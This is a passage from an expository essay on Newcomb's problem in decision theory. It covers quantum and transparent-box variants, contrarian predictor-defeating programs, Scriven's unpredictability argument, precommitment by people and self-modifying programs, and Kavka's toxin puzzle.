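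This game differs greatly from Newcomb's problem, because the umpire acts after the choice and the new payoffs give Omega a reason to be wrong. In Chi and Jeong's table, Omega earns most by leaving the box empty for somebody who one-boxes. Their result therefore concerns two players with conflicting interests.

*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) uses quantum physics to criticize causal decision theory (CDT), not to help a player. Bell's theorem concerns measurements on entangled particles that are far apart. If hidden properties of the particles settle every result in advance, and measuring one particle has no effect on the other, there is a limit to how strongly the results can be correlated. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations above that limit.

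The paper compares a follower of CDT to a physicist who believes in such hidden properties. The follower assumes that these properties, like the contents of the opaque box, are already fixed and that the choice of measurement cannot affect them. No set of probabilities for the hidden properties can then reproduce the quantum correlations, so the follower will keep turning down winning bets, whatever evidence comes in. Games that CDT's followers are bound to lose could in principle exist in nature.

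A causal decision theorist can respond by keeping the theory and revising their beliefs about what causes what. If measuring one particle does affect the other, or if the hidden properties don't exist, CDT can recommend the winning bets. The argument is therefore strongest against causal decision theorists who refuse to revise those beliefs.

The same paper argues that the quantum case is a better candidate for a real Newcomb problem than the medical examples. A person who knows her own beliefs and desires knows everything a predictor could have used, so she can work out the prediction, and the problem no longer arises. But she cannot know hidden quantum properties, if they exist, even in principle. Unlike in the quantum games, nothing in this case acts after the choice, but it also lacks a predictor and a million-dollar prize.

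### Superposed and entangled boxes

Two-boxers rely on the opaque box being either full or empty before anyone opens it. In a letter published in Scientific American (1974), a reader named Kalelkar suggested that the contents might instead be in a superposition until the player chooses. Kalelkar admitted that intuition strongly supports the two-boxers, but pointed out that it fails in the double-slit experiment, where one cannot simply assume that each electron goes through one slit or the other.

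Nozick answered with the version in which somebody has been looking into the far side of the opaque box for a week. The contents are certainly definite by then, so if Kalelkar were right, the observer's presence would significantly change the decision problem, but it does not seem to.

Superposition alone would not help one-boxers either. If the box has a fixed chance of turning out to be full, whatever the chooser does, two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more. The contents would also have to match the choice. A commenter on *Cheating Omega* proposed that Omega could arrange this by entangling the opaque box with the narrator's two coins, so that the box turns out to hold $1,000,000 if at least one coin lands heads, and blank paper of the same weight otherwise.

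The narrator would then average $750,250, the same as against an Omega that foresees the toss, but the entangled box needs no foresight. The narrator had two objections:

- Entangling the box with the coins requires interacting with them. Knowing about them isn't enough, and an Omega allowed to interfere with the coins might as well interfere with the chooser's brain.
- If the contents can change after the choice, the offer becomes a simple exchange, and any of the usual decision theories can handle it.

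The box would also have to stay almost completely isolated from its surroundings. The narrator doubted that anyone could even weigh it, though a quantum event could trigger a hammer that broke a vial and destroyed the money.

The second objection is weaker than the first. Once Omega has prepared the entangled box, neither Omega nor any device has to act again, so the commenter's proposal is closer to the original problem than Piotrowski and Sładkowski's. But the commenter's proposal ties the money to the coins, not to the choice. A chooser who looked at the coins and took both boxes regardless would average $751,000, $750 more than one who obeyed them. Omega would still have to predict whether the chooser obeys the coins, and entanglement doesn't help it do that.

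### The Omega that destroys worlds

At the end of *Cheating Omega*, the narrator takes out a phone to toss the coins, and Omega confesses that it is not a predictor. It tosses a quantum coin to decide what to "predict" and has committed itself to destroying the universe whenever it is wrong, so its record is perfect because nobody survives to see a mistake.

The narrator lists the eight combinations of Omega's coin and the two quantum tosses. Four end in destruction. In three of the others, the narrator one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, and in the fourth they two-box and get $1,000. The survivors average $750,250. If the narrator one-boxed for certain, half the worlds would still end, but every survivor would have $1,000,000. The narrator gives up the coins, takes the opaque box and finds the million. Only the next day does the narrator think of asking whether Omega was bluffing.

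Half the worlds end whatever the chooser does, because Omega's coin disagrees with any choice half the time. In the surviving worlds, the average payout is exactly what it would be if Omega had foreseen the chooser's toss, whatever the probability of two-boxing.

Omega leaves the boxes alone and insists that it has never changed the deal, but it acts after the choice, and this removes the dominance argument for two-boxing. Taking both boxes ends the world if the opaque box is full, and taking only the opaque box ends the world if that box is empty, so two-boxing is no longer better in both states. A follower of CDT who counts a destroyed world as worth nothing would value one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $500, and so take one box.

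*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) performs the same operation on paper, with prizes of $1 and $10. Its model picks a prediction and a choice at random and discards every case in which they differ. In the remaining cases, one-boxers get $10 and two-boxers get $1. Two-boxers can reply, as they do to the evidential calculation, that these figures forecast winnings but do not show the effect of the choice.

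Omega's confession also changes how much its record counts as evidence. An ordinary guesser would get 100 predictions right by luck about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so a perfect record of that length normally rules out guessing. But if a guesser destroys the world whenever it is wrong, anyone alive to inspect its record will find it perfect. If the chooser's survival doesn't count as evidence, the chooser can't use the record to tell this Omega from a flawless predictor.

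There is a good case for counting survival as evidence. A prisoner who lives through a volley from fifty marksmen should suspect that they meant to miss, even though a dead prisoner could not have wondered about it. Similarly, a chooser would be very unlikely to survive 100 rounds with a world-destroying guesser, so being alive is strong evidence for a real predictor. Believers in many worlds can reply that some branch was certain to survive, and that its inhabitants would see just what the chooser sees. Whether this reply works depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which the physics of the coin does not settle.

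A commenter on *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* suggested removing mistakes more gently, by giving the predictor a time machine so it can go back and try again after every error. Its record would again be perfect without any skill at prediction. We therefore can't tell from a flawless record whether Omega foresees choices, controls them or erases its failures.

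## What if you can find out the prediction before you choose?

A chooser could try to beat Omega by finding out what it predicted and doing the opposite, rather than by trying to hide the choice with a coin toss. The simplest way to reveal the prediction is to make both boxes transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher, who described it in 2006. A working scanner like Pitkin's would also reveal the prediction.

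### Two transparent boxes

With neither box opaque, "the second box" will mean the one that holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser looks into it before choosing, and so sees the prediction too. What matters now is the chooser's policy, a plan that covers both a full box and an empty one. Suppose for the moment that Omega fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the chooser will in fact take only that box. There are four possible policies:

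| Policy | If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Which prediction is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | One-boxes, $1,000,000 | One-boxes, $0 | "One box" |
| Always take both | Two-boxes, $1,001,000 | Two-boxes, $1,000 | "Both boxes" |
| One box only if it is full (conformist) | One-boxes, $1,000,000 | Two-boxes, $1,000 | Either |
| One box only if it is empty (contrarian) | Two-boxes, $1,001,000 | One-boxes, $0 | Neither |

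The conformist makes any prediction come true, so Omega can decide what the conformist will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, points out that predictors can control people by selecting what to tell them. An Omega that wanted to save money would predict that the conformist will take both boxes, leave the second box empty, and pay only $1,000, and its prediction would still be right. But choosers decide how they respond to each prediction. If someone would take only the second box even when they could see it was empty, Omega can be right only by predicting that they will take just that box, which means putting a million dollars in it.

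The contrarian makes every prediction false. If Omega fills the box, the contrarian takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. If Omega leaves it empty, the contrarian takes only the empty box and leaves with nothing. Omega can therefore choose which error to make. If it fills the box with probability f, the contrarian averages f × $1,001,000, which is better than a guaranteed $1,000,000 only when f is above 0.999. An Omega that cares only about accuracy has no reason to fill the box that often, since both errors are equally bad for its accuracy.

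*Embedded Agency* concludes that a contrarian can never face a predictor that is both accurate and open about its predictions. The usual statement of the transparent version avoids this problem by using a different rule for filling the box. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), for example, Omega puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the chooser would one-box *upon seeing it*. Omega therefore predicts how the chooser would respond to a full box, even if the chooser never sees one. Every policy includes a response to a full box, so Omega can be right about every policy. The table gives the average payoffs, first for a perfect Omega and then for one that mispredicts this response one time in a hundred.

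| Policy | Perfect Omega | R = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Contrarian | $0 | $10,010 |

The contrarian now gets the least money. Omega foresees that the contrarian would take both boxes if the box were full, so it leaves the box empty. The contrarian then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. This doesn't even prove Omega wrong, because Omega predicted what the contrarian would do if the box were full.

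### What the three theories advise

A follower of CDT takes both boxes, as in the original problem. A follower of EDT now does the same, because the contents are already visible and the choice is no longer evidence about what the boxes contain. Omega nearly always predicts this and leaves the second box empty.

An FDT chooser follows the conformist's policy, leaving the $1,000 behind if the box is full and taking it if the box is empty. Omega's forecast depends on what the chooser's decision procedure outputs when it receives "full box" as input, so FDT counts the million as a result of that output. The output for an empty box doesn't affect the forecast, so FDT takes the $1,000 in that case. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that FDT does better here than in the original problem. At R = 0.99 the improvement is $10 on average, because Omega wrongly leaves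 the box empty one time in a hundred and the chooser then takes the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that most people would call it rational to take both boxes when both are full. They compare this choice to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue the traveller only if the traveller really will pay $1,000 on reaching the city, where nobody can enforce the payment. If being rescued is worth $1,000,000, the payoffs match those of the transparent boxes. Yet some philosophers feel that the traveller should pay and that the chooser should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these intuitions differ because the visible cash is vivid and because refusing to pay would mean betraying a rescuer. They put little trust in intuitions that shift so easily.

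This weakens the appeal to intuition but not the causal argument, since CDT also recommends that the traveller not pay. One-boxers also lose the evidential argument when they can see the money. They can still say that people who would leave the $1,000 are the ones who get to see the million, but two-boxers can give Joyce's answer about dispositions and acts. Neal would not call this version Newcomb's problem, because Neal's conditions let choosers know something about how the predictor works but not what it predicted.

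EDT also has the difficulty that arose with Wells's light. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before looking at the boxes. If Omega foresees the blindfold and applies the original filling rule, the follower will one-box and average $990,000 instead of $11,000, so the blindfold is worth up to $979,000. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational person should never expect to lose by learning something new, and Yudkowsky and Soares count the willingness to pay for a blindfold against EDT.

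### A program that does the opposite

Even with an opaque box, a chooser might be able to calculate the prediction. As a commenter on *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* recalled, Aaronson told students that a copy of the predictor's computer would defeat it, but that they did not have one. Suppose that the predictor is a program and that the chooser, also a program, does have a copy. The contrarian can then be very short:

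```
program Contrarian:
    prediction = Predictor(text of Contrarian)
    if prediction is "one box":
        take both boxes
    otherwise:
        take one box
```

The program needs access to its own text. It can get this by containing a template of itself and instructions for copying the template into a gap in that template, a trick programmers call quining. *Undecidability everywhere?* uses an older method, in which a program that takes another program as input is given a copy of itself.

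No predictor can be right about every program that is able to run it. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any predictor that always finishes and always answers "one box" or "both boxes".
2. Put a copy of it inside Contrarian. Since the predictor always finishes, Contrarian does too.
3. If the predictor's answer about Contrarian is "one box", Contrarian takes both. If the answer is "both boxes", Contrarian takes one.
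4. The predictor is therefore wrong about Contrarian, whichever answer it gives.

A predictor that tosses coins does little better. Suppose it predicts "one box" for Contrarian with probability a, and Contrarian's copy of the predictor tosses its coins independently. The prediction is then right with probability 2a(1 − a), which is at most one half.

Omega's designer could add an exception that gives the opposite answer for this particular program. The improved predictor would be right about the old Contrarian, which still contains the old predictor. But somebody could then write a new Contrarian that contains the improved predictor. So every predictor is defeated by some contrarian, though a different predictor can get that contrarian right.

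The argument is closely related to Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which is to write one program that can determine, for any program and any input, whether the run will eventually stop. *Physical unknowables* sketches the proof. If such a tester existed, one could build a program that applies the tester to itself and then does the opposite, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping at once if the result is "runs forever". The tester would be wrong about this program, so no tester is right about all programs.

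*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) uses Turing's result to show that no single method can work out, for every possible decision-maker, whether they will ever reach a decision and what it will be. Many decisions are still predictable, and Omega can easily predict a program that always takes one box. But if Omega tried to predict Contrarian by running it, Contrarian would run Omega's program, which would run Contrarian, and so on without end, and Omega would never fill a box.

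One commenter on the lecture tried to profit from this with a plan to pick a program at random, run it, and take one box if it stopped or both if it never did. The commenter reasoned that if Omega had managed to make a prediction, the program must stop, so the chooser would win the million and also learn the answer to an unsolvable kind of problem. Another commenter pointed out that Omega can just assume the program stops and fill the box. Omega is right if the program does stop, and if it doesn't, the chooser waits forever, collects nothing and never finds out that Omega was wrong.

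### How Omega can stay ahead

Omega can protect itself by keeping the prediction secret, which is what the opaque box is for. It can still prove its skill afterwards. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson suggests that a predictor put the prediction in a sealed envelope, or send it encrypted and hold back the key until after the choice.

Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help if the chooser can calculate it, so Omega also needs more computing time than the chooser. Lloyd makes this precise by giving every decision-maker a limit of T steps and counting a failure to answer by then as a "no". A predictor can then, in principle, predict any decision by running the decision-maker's program for T steps. But no general method can predict every decision within T steps, because a contrarian could run that method before its own deadline and do the opposite of what it predicts.

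Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free even if physics determines everything they do, since nobody has a general shortcut to their own decisions. But it gives them little protection from Omega. Aaronson points out that one person can predict another with only slightly more computing power than the other has. For inputs of length n, a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. (Aaronson's own doubts about prediction concern the physics of gathering enough information about a brain.)

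Suppose a contrarian must choose within a million steps, and Omega's calculation takes ten million. The contrarian starts running a copy of Omega's program, reaches the deadline without an answer, and makes its default choice. Omega has had time to follow all million steps, so it knows what that choice is.

### Scriven's argument and the reply

Philosophers were arguing about contrarians before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) starts from predictions that cause their own failure. For example, an insurer who refuses to cover a bad driver shows that it expects another crash, and the driver may then take more care and prove the insurer wrong.

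Scriven then considered people who care more about surprising the predictor than about any difference between their options. With transparent boxes, surprising Omega would have to be worth more than $1,000 to the chooser, since that is what a contrarian gives up by taking only an empty box. Applied to Newcomb's two options, Scriven's argument runs as follows:

1. The predictor infers the choice from some body of information.
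2. The contrarian has the same information, and can draw every conclusion from it before choosing.
3. If the information implies that the contrarian will take one box, the contrarian works this out and takes both. If it implies both boxes, the contrarian takes one.
4. So the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all.

Everybody knew that announcing a prediction can make it false, which a psychologist can avoid by keeping the prediction secret. Scriven thought the new result went further, because here no true prediction can be made, even in secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." A contrarian also does better by copying the prediction and doing the opposite than by tossing a fair coin. With two options, the coin makes the prediction wrong half the time, while a successful copy lets the contrarian make it wrong every time.

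One objection was that full knowledge of a person would leave them unable to do anything other than what was predicted. Scriven answered with an experiment in which somebody guesses aloud whether he will turn left or right, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have had to say "left" or "right", so each guess has an even chance of matching what it would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied, at least once, the same announcement that an all-knowing predictor would have made.

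Another objection is that an onlooker who knows the prediction can easily foresee that the contrarian will do the opposite. Scriven replied that you learn little from knowing the one thing a person won't do. That is true when there are many options, but Newcomb's problem has only two, so the onlooker would know exactly what the contrarian will choose. Scriven added that the contrarian might want to foil the onlooker as well, but admitted that the number of predictors a contrarian can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options. In Newcomb's problem, if two predictors disagree about what someone will choose, one of them must be right.

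*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), by David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, points out that Scriven's argument assumes the predictor and the contrarian can both have enough computing time to finish. The predictor's failure means little unless it had time to finish its prediction, and the contrarian needs time to finish copying that prediction. But the time each needs depends on the time the other needs, so there may be no pair of amounts that lets both finish.

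It may be impossible for the predictor to work out the contrarian's choice while the contrarian works out the prediction and defies it. Suppose each has to follow everything the other does and then take ten more steps. If the predictor takes 1,000 steps, the contrarian needs 1,010, but then the predictor needs 1,020, and so on, so they can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the contrarian can't defy the prediction because it never learns it. If only the contrarian finishes, the predictor has to guess.

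According to Lewis and Richardson, ordinary language hides the premise that the predictor and the contrarian could both finish against each other. For any contrarian, some possible predictor could finish, and for any predictor, some possible contrarian could finish. The premise doesn't follow from these two facts, though it is easy to think it does.

The argument still fails if the contrarian has unlimited time. If an unlimited contrarian is possible, so is an unlimited predictor. When one faces the other, either both eventually finish, which is the premise in dispute, or both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle. They also reject a popular shortcut for the predictor, working out a prediction and then reversing it, because the contrarian copies the final prediction, however many reversals came before it.

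The programs support Lewis and Richardson, because for every predictor there is a Contrarian that defeats it, but no single Contrarian defeats them all. Scriven's argument still matters when the predictor and chooser are equally matched, because nobody can reliably predict a determined contrarian who knows as much and calculates as well as they do. But Omega is usually a superintelligence and the chooser a human with a few minutes to decide, so they aren't equally matched.

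### When the chooser calculates better than Omega

Suppose that the chooser really can calculate Omega's prediction and wants only money. Drescher described a case of this kind, which goes by the name "agent simulates predictor". The chooser follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that, as *Embedded Agency* explains, recommends whatever would have seemed wisest before the chooser learned anything. Omega doesn't simulate the chooser in detail, but it understands how the chooser reasons and how much computing power the chooser has. Things go wrong in this way:

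1. The chooser runs Omega's program and learns the prediction.
2. The chooser now regards the prediction as certain, whatever act they consider. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so they two-box.
3. Omega can work out from its general understanding of the chooser that this will happen, so it leaves the box empty.
4. The chooser's calculation correctly shows an empty box, and the chooser leaves with $1,000.

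A program that always took one box, and could calculate nothing, would have left with $1,000,000 if Omega recognized it as a one-boxer.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes Vladimir Slepnev's formal model, in which the chooser sometimes escapes this trap. The chooser searches for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof of $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. Omega searches for a proof of what the chooser will do. One of them reasons from Peano arithmetic, the basic axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the much stronger standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

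If the chooser has the stronger axioms, it can prove that Omega's proofs are reliable, and then that one-boxing goes with a full box, so it one-boxes and gets the million. If Omega has the stronger axioms, the chooser cannot prove that Omega is reliable, but it has enough computing time to trace Omega's calculation. It proves what Omega did, proves that two-boxing earns $1,000 more, and two-boxes. Omega can prove this in advance, so it leaves the box empty. One commenter thought that two-boxing might be right for a chooser who has no assurance that Omega's axioms are consistent. The commenter still worried that the chooser could prove that one-boxing would earn $0 but not that it would earn $1,000,000.

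A bargaining game in *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* has the same structure. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is a program that follows UDT and can simulate the human completely. The human remembers only that such programs are excellent predictors, and writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. The program gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the program is the better predictor.

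Contributors to that discussion disagreed about whether such cases count against UDT. One thought the cases unfair because Omega can predict only choosers whose reasoning is simple enough, so the payoff depends on how people decide as well as what they decide. Another imagined many rounds, with the predictor learning from earlier ones. The predictor would eventually learn any steady policy, however complicated the reasoning behind it, and the problem would then seem fair.

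Being able to see the prediction costs the chooser money here because Omega knows they will act on what they see. If Omega mistook the chooser for a simple one-boxer and filled the box, finding out the prediction would do no harm, and the chooser would leave with $1,001,000. An FDT chooser with two transparent boxes also loses nothing by looking, because they leave the other $1,000 even when they see that the big box is full. The economists' principle that information never hurts is most reliable when nobody else reacts to a person having the information.

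*Embedded Agency* gives an example with playing cards and no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob reasons well about Alice and loses money for inaccurate guesses. If Alice shows her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob will know that every hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each of those and an average of 50 cents per round. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses only 25 cents. Showing a low card is obviously better for that round, just as taking the extra $1,000 is for somebody looking at a full box, but Alice does better on average if she never shows one.

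### A prediction about the chooser's own estimate

In *The Unexpected Clanging*, the chooser's only decision is what to believe, and the outcome depends on that belief. One of two boxes contains a monkey that will clang a cymbal in an hour. Three seconds before the clang, the chooser forms a final estimate, p, of the probability that the monkey is in the first box. Before the chooser entered the room, Omega predicted p and put the monkey in the first box with probability q = p/2. If p is zero, or the chooser has no estimate, q is 1.

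No estimate can be right. If the chooser settles on 50 per cent, the true probability is 25 per cent. If they settle on 10 per cent, it is 5 per cent, and if they settle on zero, the monkey is certain to be in the first box. Somebody who knows the rule can work out the true probability once the estimate is final, but by then it is too late to change the estimate.

Without the exception at zero, an estimate of zero would be correct. A commenter on the post noted more generally that a continuous rule always leaves the chooser at least one correct estimate. If someone plots q against p on a square, an unbroken line from the left side to the right must meet the diagonal, where q equals p. For example, the line for q = 1 − p meets it at one half. To make every estimate wrong, Omega must use a rule with a sudden jump.

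The contrarian's behaviour jumps from certainly taking one box to certainly taking both. A milder contrarian might two-box with whatever probability of one-boxing Omega announces, and Omega could then truthfully announce 50 per cent. Scriven discusses a similar result by the social scientist Herbert Simon, who showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an exactly correct election forecast even though the forecast changes people's votes. Scriven objects that voters may switch suddenly when the forecast passes 50 per cent, because the expected winner changes at that point, and then there may be no correct forecast.

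The chooser's error about the monkey can be small. An estimate of p misses by p/2, so an estimate of 1 per cent is off by only half a percentage point. Another commenter noticed that a chooser rewarded for accuracy could get as close as they liked to the full reward. A harsher Omega could put the monkey in the first box if p is below one half and in the second box otherwise. The chooser's best estimate would then be 50 per cent, which would be wrong by 50 percentage points.

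## Can you prepare yourself before Omega examines you?

Causal decision theorists take both boxes because, once Omega has examined them, nothing they do can change what is in the opaque one. Somebody who hears about the boxes a week earlier can still influence the prediction, and CDT advises this person to make a binding commitment to one-boxing. With R = 0.99, a chooser who is bound averages $990,000. A chooser who stays free will take both boxes, and Omega will nearly always foresee it, so the average is $11,000. The evidential calculation gave the same two figures, but here the commitment causes the difference between them. A follower of CDT should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to make that commitment.

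Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines people who have evolved the ability to make resolutions that they automatically carry out and cannot reconsider. All decision theories agree that these people should resolve, before Omega examines them, to take one box. Once the boxes' contents were fixed, the causal decision theorists among them would wish they could still take both.

Commitments also distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of CDT would gladly accept being bound to one-box but would refuse to be bound not to smoke, because a promise about smoking cannot remove a lesion. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to the decision. A causal decision theorist can agree that the difference matters before Omega's examination and still hold that it no longer exists once the boxes are on the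 table.

Followers of EDT can also want to commit themselves in advance. In Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda, a volunteer drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random. One creates an unnoticed desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drinks the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000, whichever soda they drank. Among earlier volunteers, 90 per cent of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking, a follower of EDT therefore values chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. Before drinking, committing to a flavour is no evidence about the soda, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. The follower would therefore like to commit to vanilla before drinking, but will eat chocolate if they haven't.

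Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Three said they would take one box, and all four settled on vanilla, although one first said chocolate. Four people are too few to prove much, but their answers suggest that people can one-box without following EDT.

### Contracts, habits and rewritten programs

A contract works by changing the payoffs. Suppose the chooser agrees to pay a third party a penalty for taking both boxes. Two-boxing earns an extra $1,000, so a penalty of $1,100 makes one-boxing better even for a follower of CDT who is sure that the opaque box is full. A penalty of $900 is worse than no contract, because the chooser still takes both boxes, finds the opaque box empty and has $100 left after paying. If the third party collects only half the time, the penalty must be above $2,000.

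The third party must also refuse to bargain. Once the box is full, the chooser could offer the third party $500 to tear up the contract. The third party would otherwise receive nothing, so both would gain. Omega would foresee the deal and leave the box empty.

A habit of one-boxing doesn't change the payoffs, but it makes one-boxing more likely. Suppose the habit holds nine times in ten. If Omega foresees the lapses, the chooser gets $1,000,000 nine times in ten and $1,000 otherwise, for an average of $900,100. If Omega instead predicts whichever act is more likely, the box is always full and the lapses add $100 on average. Under that rule, a weak habit can leave the chooser worse off. Somebody who one-boxes only 40 per cent of the time always finds the box empty and averages $600, while a steady two-boxer gets $1,000. The habit is also difficult to acquire, because Omega deals with each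 person only once and so gives them no chance to practise.

A program can rewrite its own decision procedure with almost no effort, and nobody has to enforce the change. The table shows the average payoffs when Omega never errs.

| Preparation before the examination | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None, for a follower of CDT | $1,000 |
| Contract with a $900 penalty | $100 |
| Contract with a $1,100 penalty | $1,000,000 |
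| Habit that holds nine times in ten | $900,100 |
| Rewritten decision procedure | $1,000,000 |

Commitments between people usually have to be visible to work. Yudkowsky describes a game by the philosopher Edward McClennen in which the second player earns 2 by staying free to make the more profitable move. The second player can earn 3 by giving up that move, but only if the first player knows about it, so it is worth paying 0.2 for a device that rules out the move for good. A private resolution might not convince the first player, but a firm one is enough for Omega, which examines the chooser directly.

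McClennen also compared two ways of sticking to a plan. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to give in to the Sirens, whereas a resolute person would sail past without being tied. Likewise, a resolute one-boxer gets the million without paying for a contract.

### What a self-modifying program would do

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky claimed that an artificial intelligence built to two-box would rewrite itself to one-box if it considered the problem in advance. *Timeless Decision Theory* sets out the reasoning:

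1. The program chooses whatever act has the best causal consequences, and it expects to meet Omega soon.
2. It can leave itself unchanged. Omega will then find a two-boxer, and the program will get $1,000.
3. It can add an exception, so that it follows its old rule except in Newcomb's problem, where it takes one box. Omega will then find a one-boxer, and the program will get $1,000,000.
4. The rewrite causes the better result, so the old rule itself recommends it.

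Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure "reflectively inconsistent" if its user would prefer a different one. This is not always a fault. If a superintelligence threatened to kill a parent's daughter unless the parent chose between two boxes purely by alphabetical order, a program facing the same threat would do well to add an exception for that one choice. Yudkowsky therefore counts the inconsistency against a procedure only in fair problems, where the payoff depends on the choice alone, and he thinks Newcomb's problem is one.

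A causal decision theorist can deny the inconsistency. Ulysses expected his preferences to change, but the causal decision theorist prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout and seeks a commitment only to influence Omega, which a decision made after the examination cannot do. Yudkowsky answers that somebody who one-boxes on the spot finds the million just as reliably as somebody who resolved to do so last week, so a chooser who pays for a commitment is buying something that others get for nothing. The causal decision theorist replies that the early decider causes the million to be in the box, while the late decider only finds it there. They disagree about whether two decisions with the same payoff count as the same even if their effects differ.

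The rewrite helps only if Omega examines the program afterwards. People on LessWrong call the program that a follower of CDT would create "Son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, it one-boxes if Omega examined it after its creation, but two-boxes if Omega examined the original program and worked out what the new one would do. Suppose the rewrite happens at noon. If Omega examines the program at one o'clock, the rewrite causes the box to be full. If Omega examined the original at eleven, nothing that happens at noon can affect the contents, so the original has no reason to make its successor leave $1,000 behind. Omega can foresee this at eleven and leave the box empty. Any programs that Son of CDT later writes will keep noon as the cut-off.

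The cut-off matters less to a chooser who does not know when Omega will examine them. If x is the chance that a perfect Omega has already done so, binding oneself to one-box in every case loses $1,000 with probability x and gains $999,000 otherwise. Under CDT, the commitment is worthwhile as long as x is below 0.999, so a chooser who is 99 per cent sure of being too late should still make it.

### Burgess's two stages and the last-minute switch

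Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem at the point where the predictor has gathered its information. Before that point, the chooser can influence whether the million goes into the box, and should commit to one-boxing. After it, two-boxing is the rational choice. Burgess argues that the high expected value of one-boxing relies on evidence the chooser would have only by taking one box. While deliberating, the chooser lacks that evidence, and on the evidence they do have, two-boxing is always better.

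This fits CDT's advice at both times. But if two-boxing is rational in the second stage, a committed chooser who stays rational will want to break the commitment, and Omega will predict this. The chooser therefore needs a commitment that they cannot break, or will not break even when breaking it would get them more money.

Some of the people who wrote to *Scientific American* had noticed the two stages thirty years earlier. In Gardner's column, Nozick reports that a number of them said their choice would depend on when the predictor acted. If it had made its prediction before they first considered the problem, they would take both boxes. If not, they would do their best to decide on one box, so that the predictor would base its prediction on that decision. Some added that they hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick's only reply, in brackets, was that they "gave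 the predictor too little credit."

The bluff would work against a predictor that looked only at what people currently intend. But Omega predicts the final act, and it can examine a plan to switch like any other thought the chooser has. If Omega detects the plan and leaves the box empty with probability d, the bluffer averages $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × d. This is more than a sincere one-boxer's $1,000,000 only if d is below 0.001, so the bluffer must fool Omega more than 999 times in 1,000 to gain anything.

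Someone who only hopes that their resolve to take one box will weaken has no plan for Omega to find. To Omega, this person is much like someone who decides by flipping a coin. On average, a 5 per cent chance of suddenly changing their mind and taking both boxes gains them $50 if Omega predicts the likelier choice, and costs them $49,950 if Omega foresees the change.

Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball is in flight. They argue that a rational person's intentions fit together over time, which links the choice to how Omega predicted it, and that the standard case for two-boxing is therefore mistaken. The comparison explains well why bluffing Omega fails, since a golfer who means to stop at impact will swing differently before it. It is less persuasive as a reason to one-box, because a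 golfer who did manage to stop at impact would not change the ball's flight.

### The toxin puzzle

The letter-writers assumed that they could decide on one box while expecting to take two. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) casts doubt on this with a story that involves no prediction. A billionaire offers somebody a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The person will receive $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if a reliable brain scanner shows that, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. They don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in their account hours before they would drink.

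It looks like an easy way to get rich, but each plan for collecting the money runs into trouble:

- Intending to drink and then changing one's mind does not work, because a person who plans to change their mind does not intend to drink.
- A binding arrangement would work, such as a promise to somebody who would never release them from it, or a contract to give everything they own to their least favourite political party if they don't drink. The billionaire's rules forbid these, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.
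- Evidence that earlier winners had all gone on to drink might help, as it does for one-boxers. But nobody has had the offer before.
- Gritting one's teeth at midnight and muttering "I will drink that toxin" is not the same as intending to.

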